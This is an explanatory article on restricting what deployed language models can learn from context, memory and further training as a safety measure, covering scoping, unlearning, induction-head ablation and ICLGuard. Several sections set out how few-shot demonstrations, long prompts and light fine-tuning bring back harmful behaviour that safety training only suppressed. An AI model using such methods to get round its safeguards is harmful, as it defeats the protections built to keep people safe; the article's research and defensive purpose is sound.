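# Limiting what deployed AI models can learn, and how far they generalize, as a safety measure

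## What is restricted, and why

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a database. These systems keep adapting after release. They pick up new tasks from the text they are given, many keep notes from one conversation to the next, and all of them apply their training to situations it never covered. Most of their usefulness and some of their danger depend on these abilities. Safety researchers have therefore asked whether developers can deliberately limit them to make a model easier to control while keeping it useful.

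### Training, weights and context

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training. Training usually has two steps. In pretraining, the developer gradually adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting a huge collection of text, mostly from the internet. The model gets most of its knowledge from this step. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of data, for example to turn it from a predictor of web pages into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.

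Once a model is deployed, meaning that people have started using it, its weights normally stay fixed. An agent that solves a hard request today "starts from zero when it recurs tomorrow" (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026, *Learning on the Job*). The context, however, varies from one request to the next. It consists of all the text the model can read while answering: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, documents, search results and any notes the system has recalled.

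### Three ways a deployed system still changes

A model whose weights are fixed can still get better at a task, or learn a new one, from its context alone, which researchers call in-context learning. The context often includes demonstrations, which are worked examples of the task. A model shown ten customer complaints, each with the code of the department that handled it, will probably sort the eleventh correctly, even if the company invented its codes after the model was trained. The model loses this ability when the examples are removed. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a survey of open problems, points out that developers use in-context learning to steer models and build agents, while attackers use it to get around safeguards. Nobody understands the mechanism well enough to predict how a given context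 will affect a deployed model.

Persistent memory makes such lessons last. The system saves notes or records from one conversation and puts them into the context of a later one. ChatGPT does this, and since June 2026 it has also revised its notes as time passes (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*). Memory can change what a system can do as well as what it recalls about a user. Tablan and colleagues gave an agent 97 simulated bank-customer tasks, with four attempts at each, and had it write a short rule for itself after every attempt. Its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same agent without memory when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also received the correct solution after each failure. The researchers work for a company that sells such memory. The later attempts also repeated the earlier tasks, so a good part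 of the gain comes from having the answer stored. Still, with corrections and no change to its weights, the agent solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it had never solved without memory.

The third way is to update the weights. A developer may fine-tune the model again, a customer may do so through a paid service, or a system may train on its own experience. These updates are harder to supervise than notes in an external store, where someone can read, correct or delete a single record. Once an experience has spread across the weights, its effects are hard to locate and much harder to remove, according to the survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026). Repeated updates can also damage earlier knowledge. Training and use are also becoming less separate. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan and colleagues had a model of 27 billion weights study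 its own failures on mathematics problems and edit itself. Its accuracy rose by 6.6 points on 490 problems it had not seen, according to Faisal's *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (2026).

### Generalization

Suppose an apprentice locksmith practises on forty locks of a few common makes. If she can then open another lock of the same makes, she has generalized within the range of her practice. If she can open an antique safe by reasoning from how locks work, she has generalized beyond it. Machine-learning researchers call the range of cases that the training data come from the distribution, and they call cases unlike those data out-of-distribution. A locksmith who could open only the forty practice locks would be useless, but the skill she uses to let customers back into their own flats works equally well on their neighbours' flats.

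Language models have the same problem, and their generalization is also uneven. Anwar and colleagues note that developers do most fine-tuning in English and that its effects tend to carry over to many other languages, which saves developers from writing examples of good behaviour in every language. But the effects stop carrying over in unexpected places, for example in a language with little training text. Anwar and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which good accuracy on familiar data did not predict good accuracy on unfamiliar data. Abilities may also generalize further than the developer would like. For example, a model good enough at biology to help with research might also help someone build a biological weapon.

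### A system that cannot need not be trusted

Most safety work on language models aims to make them behave well with the abilities they have. This is usually called alignment, and an aligned system tries to do what its developer intends. A developer can also restrict the abilities themselves. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes between capabilities (what a system can do) and propensities (whether it would do it). Even an unaligned system might remain under control if the measures around it are strong enough.

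Restrictions on learning and generalization limit a model's capabilities, on the reasoning that a model need not be trusted with an ability it cannot acquire or extend. A bank's chatbot that knows no chemistry, and cannot learn any, does not need good judgement about who should get chemical advice. This approach is attractive because nobody can yet inspect a model's motives with much confidence, but it depends entirely on the model being unable to acquire or extend the restricted ability.

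Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made an influential case for this approach in *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. He began with the observation that models kept turning out to be good at things their developers had trained them to be bad at. He cited work showing that as few as ten fine-tuning examples could undo a model's safety training, and that even harmless examples could partly undo it. Casper's explanation was that fine-tuning rewards outward behaviour, so it tends to change that behaviour while leaving what the model learned in pretraining largely intact.

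His remedy was to scope models, so that in high-stakes settings a model would have only the knowledge its job requires. That job can be broad, so not every model has to be a specialist, but no job requires a model that can do everything. Passive scoping works like a whitelist, leaving the model incapable of anything except the intended task. Active scoping works like a blacklist, removing particular dangerous abilities. Passive scoping can help with dangers nobody has thought of, which developers cannot blacklist, because a model with few abilities outside its job has fewer ways to surprise them.

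Casper wanted to be able to keep facts, tendencies such as dishonesty, and skills out of models. He added skills after a commenter, Thomas Kwa, observed that a model's knowledge of coding is more than a list of facts. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, raised a persistent problem: some ignorance makes a model less safe, because a model that should not deceive people still needs to understand deceit to notice when a user is deceiving it.

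Anwar and colleagues describe an engineering trade-off between safety and performance, with two "knobs" for adjusting it. A developer can limit a model's interfaces (the tools and sensors it can use) or its knowledge. They expect problems with both, because people may find easy ways around interface limits, and limiting knowledge may reduce ability across the board. Characteristics of agency might serve as a third knob. An agent told how to do a task, and not just given a goal, will produce fewer inventive solutions and fewer unpleasant surprises. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether anyone can build "savants", models that excel in some fields and stay ignorant of chosen others, and whether the trade-off is fundamental. One training method had improved both safety and performance, while other work argued that safety must greatly reduce performance.

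Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, argue that developers should treat the two goals separately. Alignment depends on context. An explanation that is fine in a classroom may be illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as lessons. They define capability control as setting hard limits that hold in every context, even when someone is trying to elicit the restricted ability. They recommend imposing these limits at three layers (the training data, the model's weights and internal workings, and the system around the model) because no single layer is fully reliable.

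They answer two objections. The first is that a perfectly aligned model would need no hard limits. They reply that context can mislead such a model, which seems right, because a good liar can fool a well-meaning assistant but cannot get it to reveal what it does not know. The second is that knowledge in a large model is too entangled to remove without damaging the rest. They concede that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that making an ability harder to recover already stops most realistic attackers. That is a reasonable security goal, though much weaker than making recovery impossible, and the thing to measure is how much harder recovery becomes.

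### What developers can limit

The proposals differ mainly in where they intervene. Some weaken in-context learning or filter what enters the context. Others limit what the model knows, either by leaving material out of the training data or by unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities. Unlearning normally needs a forget set, the material the model should lose, and a retain set, the material it should keep. Narrow models, which are built or cut down to do one job or work in one field, are restricted further. The idea is related to the older proposal to build AI as tools instead of agents.

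Other methods leave the model broad. Some try to stop a behaviour learned in fine-tuning from spreading to situations where it is unwanted. Capability gating switches off part of a model's internal computation for a given user or request. It follows the rule of least privilege from computer security, under which each request gets only the access it needs. *No More, No Less* (2026) applies this rule to language models. An operator can also limit persistent memory or keep the weights fixed after release.

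These methods differ in whether they suppress an ability, leaving it in the model but hidden, or remove it so that no one can recover it. Filters around a model can only suppress abilities, and Siddiqui and colleagues say that training on examples of good behaviour, or on human preferences, mainly suppresses them too. Unlearning aims to remove abilities but often only suppresses them. Suppression and removal can look identical in ordinary use. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) describes three models whose 300 ordinary outputs contained no trace of a certain kind of content, although all three produced it when asked directly.

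### Four questions

A restriction can therefore look good on one test and be worthless. Four questions bring out most of what matters:

1. How much of the target ability does the model lose?
2. What does the restriction cost on nearby useful tasks?
3. What does it cost on distant ones?
4. How much effort brings the ability back?

Casper's running example was a model scoped against bioterrorism. The model should fail an exam on making new pathogens, even when the questions come in an unusual form or in a language with little training text. It should still pass a school biology exam, because school biology is boundary knowledge, meaning harmless knowledge close in subject to what the developer wants to remove. The method should also work better than the easiest alternative, telling an ordinary model to pretend it doesn't know.

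In the comments under his post, Casper sketched a way to measure this. Take a number of textbooks and a matching examination for each. Make a model unlearn one textbook, score it on every examination, and repeat for the other textbooks. The whole grid then has to be filled in again for each method of recovering lost knowledge. A commenter called Gabe M proposed a formula for a similar test, based on a well-known set of four-option questions in 57 subjects, where blind guessing scores 25%. If the model scores $x$ on the subject that it should have lost, the strength of the unlearning is

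$$\min\left(\frac{1-x}{0.75},\ \frac{x}{0.25}\right)$$

The strength equals 1 when the model scores exactly at chance. It is lower when the model scores below chance, because a model that reliably avoids the right answer must still be able to identify it. For a subject that the model should keep, retention is $(b-0.25)/(a-0.25)$, where $a$ is the score before the change and $b$ is the score after. The final mark is the strength multiplied by the average retention. For example, if the model ends up scoring 40% on the target subject and drops from 70% to 61% on every other subject, strength and retention are both 0.8, and the mark is 0.64.

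Average retention can hide severe damage to one subject. If unlearning virology also destroyed medical genetics and left the other 55 subjects untouched, average retention would still be about 0.98, but the loss would matter to a hospital. Damage tends to fall close to the target, and broad benchmarks dilute it, so losses in nearby and distant subjects need separate figures.

The effort needed to get around a restriction can be measured in examples of further training, hours of computing, or attempts at a prompt. Unlearned knowledge can return after a little further training, which is called relearning, and this can happen without an attacker. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) tests whether an unwanted behaviour returns after training on the data that first produced it, and also after training on ordinary reasoning problems, which a customer might do without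 thinking about the restriction. How easily a restriction can be undone matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights, remove every outer filter, and fine-tune the model as they please.

Casper also asked that restrictions hold against in-context learning, which involves no further training. A model scoped against bioterrorism should be no help to a would-be bioterrorist even with the relevant research papers in its context.

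## How a language model learns from its context

A language model learns from its context with the same fixed weights it uses to write, and has no separate part for learning. A developer who wants to limit this learning therefore has to identify the parts of the model responsible for it and find out what else they do.

The model passes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens, weighting some more than others, and add it to the calculation at the current token. Most explanations of in-context learning begin with attention heads because they carry information from earlier parts of a prompt to later ones.

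### Induction heads and function vectors

Suppose a story introduces a Mrs Quillfeather, a name that occurs nowhere in the training data. The next time the text reaches "Quill", the model predicts "feather". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) attributes this to a pair of attention heads in different layers. The earlier head records, at each token, which token came just before it, so "feather" is marked as having followed "Quill". When "Quill" appears again, the later head, called an induction head, finds "feather" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes the two steps as matching and copying.

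The pair relies on patterns in the context, so it also works on names, codes and formats that were not in the training data. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, even in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models, the heads appeared during training just as this ability improved, and removing them weakened it.

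However, copying cannot explain how a model completes "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:" with "Nairobi", which appears nowhere in the prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads that condense the demonstrations into a function vector, a list of numbers that represents the task. Adding this vector to the model's computation makes the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful demonstrations. Only some of these heads also behave like induction heads on repeated random text.

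Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion weights. They disabled between 1% and 20% of a model's heads and tested it on 19 tasks, with ten demonstrations in each prompt. Removing either kind of head hurt performance. But many heads score fairly high as both kinds, so the researchers repeated the test, sparing the strongest function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models above a billion weights, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still cut accuracy sharply. On Olsson's measure of in-context learning, however, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million weights. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using two definitions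 of in-context learning.

The two mechanisms also seem to be related. In the Pythia family of models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that the simpler mechanism helps the model develop the more complex one, though some function-vector heads never went through an induction stage. They suggest removing induction heads during training to see what happens to the rest. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that training on longer contexts slows the appearance of induction heads.

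Induction heads are still essential for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on predicting artificial sequences of tokens with all their induction heads disabled. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did only a little better. Induction heads probably matter more here than in ordinary tasks because such sequences contain no familiar task for a function vector to represent. A developer who disabled only the induction heads of a large model would damage its ability to continue new patterns but would probably leave it able to learn ordinary tasks from demonstrations.

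### The context as a kind of training

Another theory is that the heads together train a temporary "inner model" while the model reads its demonstrations, using something similar to gradient descent. Developers use gradient descent to train models by repeatedly measuring the error on some examples and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it.

A small case shows how this could work. Let each demonstration pair an input $x_i$, which is a list of numbers, with an answer $y_i$, and let the rule to be learned have the form $y = w \cdot x$. Start from $w = 0$ and take one step of gradient descent, of size $\eta$, on the squared error. The result is $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction for a new input $x$ is

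$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

Each known answer counts in proportion to how closely its input resembles the new one. An attention head also sums information from earlier tokens, weighted by a kind of resemblance, so a simplified head can carry out this training step while the model's weights stay fixed.

The evidence is strongest for small models trained on simple mathematical problems and more indirect for real language models. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, cite work that found similarities between the effects of demonstrations and fine-tuning, but they consider the mechanism unresolved. If the theory is even roughly right, a deployed model with fixed weights still trains on its context but loses the result when the context ends.

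### Recognizing a task and learning one

A model can do well on a task when given demonstrations, yet learn almost nothing from them. If it sees film reviews marked "positive" and "negative", it can tell that the task is to judge sentiment, which it already knows how to do. Pan and colleagues call this "task recognition", and they use the term "task learning" for cases where the model picks up a new link between inputs and answers.

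To separate recognizing a task from learning it, the researchers tested three families of models on 16 classification datasets. When the demonstrations had random labels, they could show what kind of task it was but not how to do it. Accuracy stayed above chance and hardly changed with the size of the model or the number of demonstrations. Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights beat chance by about ten points after eight demonstrations. In another test, the researchers removed all description of the task and replaced the labels with meaningless numbers, so that only task learning could help. Small models did poorly, but large ones improved steadily with more demonstrations. After 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with the meaningless labels as with the real ones.

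Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested whether models learn a task from the examples in the prompt or recognize one they already know. They flipped the labels in the prompt, so that every positive review was labelled "negative", and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignored the flip would keep its usual accuracy, and one that learned the flipped rule perfectly would fall towards zero. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The GPT-3 models, including the largest, never fell clearly below the 50% expected from guessing.

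Later work supports the trend but complicates it. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) confirms that flipped labels sway larger models more easily, and treats this partly as a weakness, because wrong examples also mislead them more. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, even with the largest number of examples tested, so what models learn in pretraining is hard to override completely. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition correlates with worse in-context learning.

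If a developer restricts a model by removing an ability from its weights, the model can no longer rely on task recognition for that ability. It can still learn the ability from its context through task learning, and the largest models are best at this.

### How well current models learn from context

A model that learns that "foo" means "positive" has learned very little. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder test. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing material that models should not know from training, such as the laws of an invented country, a new programming language or the manual of a fictional product. When a model attempted the 1,899 accompanying tasks without the contexts, it solved fewer than 1% of them.

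With the context, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. They did worst when they had to work out a rule from data or operate inside a simulated environment. In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery and told the model to skip the safety checks by using a command that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused the command, but the safe plan it offered left out the airspace request that the manual required. Ignoring the context contributed to 55% of GPT-5.1's failures and misapplying it contributed to 61%, with some failures involving both.

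CL-bench's scoring makes these models look worse than they are. A task has 16.6 criteria on average, and an answer must meet all of them to pass. If a model met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only about a quarter of the tasks. A model can therefore learn a lot from its context and still score low, and someone trying to misuse it may not need an answer that is right in every detail.

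Progress on the test has been slow. In September 2026, the AllSpark Team's *Learning to Learn from Context* reported scores of 27.6% for Hy4-preview and 27.0% for Kimi K3. GPT-5.1 had reached 28.1% with a method that makes it list requirements, check its answer and repair it, according to *Ask Before You Answer* (2026). These comparisons leave out the strongest American models of late 2026, so they may understate what is possible. On a companion test built from everyday material such as game logs and personal tracking data, the best of twelve models, GPT-5.5, scored 22.2%, as BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* reports. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) found that twelve methods brought only limited gains over giving the model the whole context, so better preparation of the material does not seem to solve the problem.

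Training helps more. The AllSpark Team took 3,515 public documents and changed the names and numbers in them, so that remembering the originals would not help. They then trained a model with 35 billion weights on about 10,000 questions that required the altered documents. Its score on CL-bench rose from 13.7% to 24.6%, slightly above that of a model with 2.4 trillion weights, while its scores on tests of general knowledge hardly changed. Knowledge and the ability to learn from context are therefore at least partly separate, so a model restricted to little knowledge can still become good at learning from whatever a user gives it.

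### The Bayesian account

Safety training is usually meant to make a model unlikely to do something it could do. The Bayesian account of in-context learning describes how demonstrations change that likelihood. A model learns many kinds of text in pretraining, and it starts each conversation with a prior, which is its initial expectation about which kind of text the conversation is. Each demonstration is evidence, and the model updates this expectation roughly according to Bayes' rule.

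Suppose the prior odds of a certain behaviour are 1 to 1,000, and each demonstration triples them. The odds are 729 to 1,000 after six demonstrations and 2,187 to 1,000 after seven, at which point the behaviour is more likely than not. If further safety training cuts the prior odds by a factor of a thousand, to one in a million, the behaviour becomes more likely than not after 13 demonstrations, only six more than before.

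If $r$ is the factor by which each demonstration multiplies the odds, the number of demonstrations needed is

$$n > \frac{\log(1/\text{prior odds})}{\log r}$$

The prior affects the number of demonstrations needed only through its logarithm, so slowing the learning raises that number far more than lowering the prior does. If each demonstration multiplied the odds by 1.1 instead of 3, it would take 73 demonstrations to pass even odds. If demonstrations had no effect on the odds, no number of them would be enough.

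Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this account into a formula that researchers can fit to real models. The probability that a model gives to the next example of a behaviour, after $n$ demonstrations, is

$$p(n) = w_n P^+ + (1-w_n)\,P^- \quad\text{where}\quad \frac{w_n}{1-w_n} = \frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{Kn}$$

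Here $w_n$ is the model's updated expectation of the behaviour. It starts at the prior $\rho^+$, and $\rho^-$ is the prior of everything else. $P^+$ is the probability of an example if the behaviour is the right description of the text, and $P^-$ is its probability if another description is right. $K$ measures how efficiently the model learns from each example. Each example multiplies the odds of the behaviour by $(P^+/P^-)^K$.

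Arora and colleagues first tried the formula on small models trained on artificial text from five sources. Given the first 5% of a learning curve, it predicted the rest with an average error of about 5%, compared with 6% for the best of three rival formulas. On seven real models, with 1 to 405 billion weights, it did about as well as its rivals, so the researchers do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. The formula's advantage is that its terms can be interpreted, which let the researchers examine which ones safety training changes.

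In the small models, a modest amount of fine-tuning on one source mainly lowered the model's prior for the other four sources and left its knowledge of them intact. Heavier fine-tuning also damaged that knowledge, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before the prior changed. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs changed more of the model's knowledge, including its knowledge of the source the training was supposed to favour.

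The comparison most relevant to safety is between two versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, one straight from pretraining and one that Meta had also trained to follow instructions and behave well. The trained version had a lower prior for harmful behaviour, but a long enough series of demonstrations brought the behaviour back. Arora and colleagues conclude that the training changed the prior but not how readily the model learns from demonstrations. They add that this may be because developers use so little computing for this stage compared with pretraining, so more of this training might have a greater effect. One pair of fairly small models cannot settle the question, but the result is consistent with the view that safety training suppresses harmful behaviour without removing it.

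### What a long enough prompt can do

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem along the same lines. They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness, and treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

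The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The badly behaved part has some weight, however small, so $\alpha > 0$.
- It stays bad after every possible prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number $\gamma$.
- It stays distinguishable from the well-behaved part. Each further sentence drawn from it must favour it by more than $\beta$ on average, on a logarithmic scale, however long the text already is.

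Then, for any margin $\epsilon$, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and the number of sentences it needs is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

With $\alpha$ at one in a thousand, a margin of 0.1 and each sentence tripling the odds, the formula gives a prompt of about ten sentences. As in the Bayesian account, making the bad part rarer adds little to the prompt length needed. Wolf and colleagues extend the result to three common defences. A fixed opening instruction to behave well lengthens the necessary prompt in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's refusals counteract the user's prompting, so the user has to write more in total. Sampling $n$ answers and picking the best-behaved one adds only $\log n$ to the expression in brackets.

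The researchers estimated that a prompt of about three sentences would be enough to make a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights disagreeable, and in a test the actual model became disagreeable at about that length. They could not extract the bad part of the model, so they used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a substitute for that part. The result is consistent with the theorem but does not show that real models divide into a good part and a bad part.

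The assumptions are stronger than they look. Almost any model has some small chance of writing a rude sentence, but it may not contain a part that stays rude after every prompt. Safety training might also teach a model that users often write harmful things and that a refusal comes next. Harmful text in the prompt would then be weak evidence that the model itself should behave badly, so $\beta$ would shrink and a longer prompt would be needed. The little evidence available points the other way. Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\beta$ was five times larger in the safety-trained Llama 2 than in the pretrained version. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to trigger with a prompt.

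The theorem also doesn't cover filters outside the model, and a strict limit on prompt length could in principle block the attack, though it would rule out the long prompts that some models now accept, which can run to millions of tokens. More importantly, the theorem concerns behaviour the model already has. If a developer really removed an ability, $\alpha$ would be zero and the prompt would have nothing to bring out. The user would have to teach the model instead, and results on CL-bench suggest that this is much harder, at least when every detail has to be right.

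### Usefulness and vulnerability

In *The Alignment Problem in Context* (Millière, 2023), the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that models are useful largely because they can take on new tasks from a prompt, and that attackers exploit this same ability. Fine-tuning even strengthens it, because it makes models better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Developers also rely on this ability when they put rules of conduct at the start of the context. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it loved him, the company added instructions against discussing sentience or being impolite, and the chatbot's behaviour improved. But the model receives the developer's rules and the attacker's text in the same context. Millière concludes that developers cannot make such models safe without severely reducing their capabilities.

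The first part of this argument is well supported. In the AllSpark experiment, the training that improved learning from documents also raised a score for following instructions from 57.7% to 71.7%. The researchers did not measure whether the model also became easier to misuse, but the improvement probably applies to harmful instructions too.

The conclusion is less secure, because usefulness and vulnerability do not always rise together. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with versions trained to follow instructions. The trained versions were better at learning meaningless labels, with the smallest gaining 9.6 points, but they also relied more on what they already knew when labels were flipped. When all labels were flipped, a PaLM model without this training fell to 31% accuracy, while none of the trained versions fell below chance. Similarly, the trained version of Llama 3.1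 learned better than the original on every kind of test except the harmful one.

The two cases show that training can change what a model learns from its context without weakening its learning in general, so how much useful learning a restriction removes has to be measured case by case. Neither case refutes Millière, because long series of harmful demonstrations still worked on Llama 3.1, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, readily learned flipped labels.

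## Weakening or filtering what the context can teach

Methods for limiting in-context learning differ mainly in how well they separate harmful lessons from useful ones. The least selective methods disable the parts of the model that learn from context, regardless of what it would learn. The most selective leave those parts working and try to control which material can influence the answer.

### Disabling induction heads

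Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, disabled induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. To find these heads, they gave each model a random string of 50 tokens repeated four times and scored every head by how strongly it attended to the token that had followed the current one in earlier repeats. They then took the top 1% or 3% of heads (1% is about ten of Llama's 1,024) and replaced each head's output with that head's average output over ordinary text. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

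In one task, the models had to label four-letter strings "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters, as in XHXH, and "Bar" if they were random. After ten demonstrations, Llama was right 91.3% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 59.7% with 1% of its heads disabled and to 51.5%, about chance, with 3% disabled. Disabling the same shares of heads at random instead reduced it only to 85.9% and 79.7%. InternLM's accuracy fell less, from 88.1% to 72.5% with 3% of its heads disabled.

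The researchers also measured how much ten demonstrations improved accuracy on ordinary language tasks. Disabling 1% of Llama's heads removed 64% of this gain on a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, compared with 12% for random heads. With those heads disabled, the demonstrations slightly lowered accuracy on film reviews. Accuracy without demonstrations usually fell less, so most of the damage was to learning from the context.

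These losses look larger than the ones Yin and Steinhardt found, probably in part because Yin and Steinhardt left the strongest function-vector heads intact. Crosbie and Shutova did not, so they may have disabled some heads that act as both induction and function-vector heads. They also note that they cannot tell from their experiments whether other mechanisms contribute.

The researchers were studying how models work and did not test whether the damaged models resisted harmful demonstrations. Even if the models did, the loss of ability would be hard to accept. The same heads copy harmless patterns, and almost every job requires some learning of this kind. A customer-service model without these heads, for example, would struggle with unfamiliar names and reference numbers as well as new filing codes.

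### Training a model to rely on its weights

A developer can also influence how much a model uses its context through the choice of training data. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, describe a model's prediction as a mixture:

$$f = \alpha\, g + (1-\alpha)\, h$$

Here $g$ predicts from what the weights have memorized, $h$ predicts from examples in the context, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can differ for every input. Training moves $\alpha$ towards whichever predictor makes smaller errors on that input. The error of $g$ shrinks as the model sees an input more often. With $C$ possible answers and $N$ sightings, its excess over the smallest possible error is roughly

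$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log N}{N}$$

For ten possible answers, this comes to about 1.04 after ten sightings and 0.03 after a thousand. The error of $h$ cannot fall below a certain level, because irrelevant examples in the context keep distorting its predictions. The theory therefore predicts that models use context for rare things and memory for common ones, and that in-context learning on a subject can fade as training continues. Small models trained on artificial data behaved this way. When the researchers made the inputs too noisy to memorize reliably, in-context learning lasted.

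They then tried the idea on Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on eight questions about where people live, half with real names and half with invented ones, and it learned six of the answers. They then wrote prompts that contradicted the training, for example by stating that Kaitlyn lives in the imaginary city of Kjheergg, and asked where she lives. The original model always answered Kjheergg, but the fine-tuned model answered Kingston, the city it had memorized. It also gave the memorized answer for one of the invented people, and for another it gave a city that was in neither the prompt nor the training data. In at least four of the eight cases it still followed the prompt, although the memorized answer had usually become much more probable.

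The effect was fragile. When the prompt named a familiar city such as Toronto, the fine-tuned model almost always accepted it, and adding a remark about the weather made the memorized answers much less likely. As a safeguard, memorization would cover only the facts a developer had thought to train. It would also prevent legitimate corrections, such as an update saying that Kaitlyn has moved, and would do little against a user who teaches the model something new, because the model would have memorized nothing that contradicts it.

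Active forgetting instead makes a model rely more on its context. A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that stores part of what it has learned about that token. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) replaced all the embeddings with random numbers every 1,000 training steps. The model kept losing what it had stored about each word, so it had to infer the word's role from the sentence, as a reader can tell that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug".

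In small models trained normally on an artificial grammar task, the ability to handle words with random embeddings appeared early and then vanished. Active forgetting kept this ability nearly perfect, but the models could no longer store lasting information in their embeddings. Anand and colleagues therefore stopped the resets after a chosen number of steps. The resulting models memorized common words and used context for rare ones, and stopping the resets later made them rely more on context. A related form of fine-tuning, which temporarily gave random embeddings to about 10% of tokens, made GPT-2 large better at logical arguments containing unknown words.

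A developer who wanted a less teachable model would instead train it without resets on repetitive data. In the artificial task, models trained normally on the most uneven data eventually lost in-context learning altogether. They did well on common words but failed on rare ones, which in a real product would include many names and technical terms. This control has not been shown to work at scale, and Anand and colleagues leave large-scale pretraining to future work.

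### Switching off learning for chosen data

Si, Backes and Zhang (2024), in *ICLGuard*, tried to stop a model from learning from particular kinds of data while leaving the rest of its in-context learning alone. An owner might, for instance, want to forbid users from classifying a political group's posts. ICLGuard freezes the original model and trains a small module attached to it, using the sum of three losses, which are measures of error that training reduces:

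- The disable loss applies to prompts containing forbidden data with demonstrations. It trains the module to reproduce the original model's output probabilities with those of the known labels set to zero.
- The maintenance loss applies to other data with demonstrations and trains the module to leave the output as it was. An owner cannot collect all permitted data, so the researchers used text sampled from the model itself, with random labels.
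- The utility loss keeps the model's internal representation of ordinary text close to the original.

The main test used a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights, 100 examples of forbidden data and 16 demonstrations per prompt. The table gives the model's accuracy when the forbidden task was judging the sentiment of financial news, where guessing among the three labels would score about 33%.

| Task | Original model | Disable loss only | All three losses |
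|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news (forbidden) | 80% | 28% | 31% |
| Film reviews | 93% | 59% | 80% |
| Types of question | 70% | 32% | 68% |
| News topics | 90% | 23% | 82% |

With the disable loss alone, the model lost most of its in-context learning on all tasks. Adding the other two losses restored most of it, but learning on film reviews was still impaired, probably because they share the labels "positive" and "negative" with financial news. Replacing the sampled text with real film reviews removed that damage. This helps only if the owner knows in advance which neighbouring tasks need protection.

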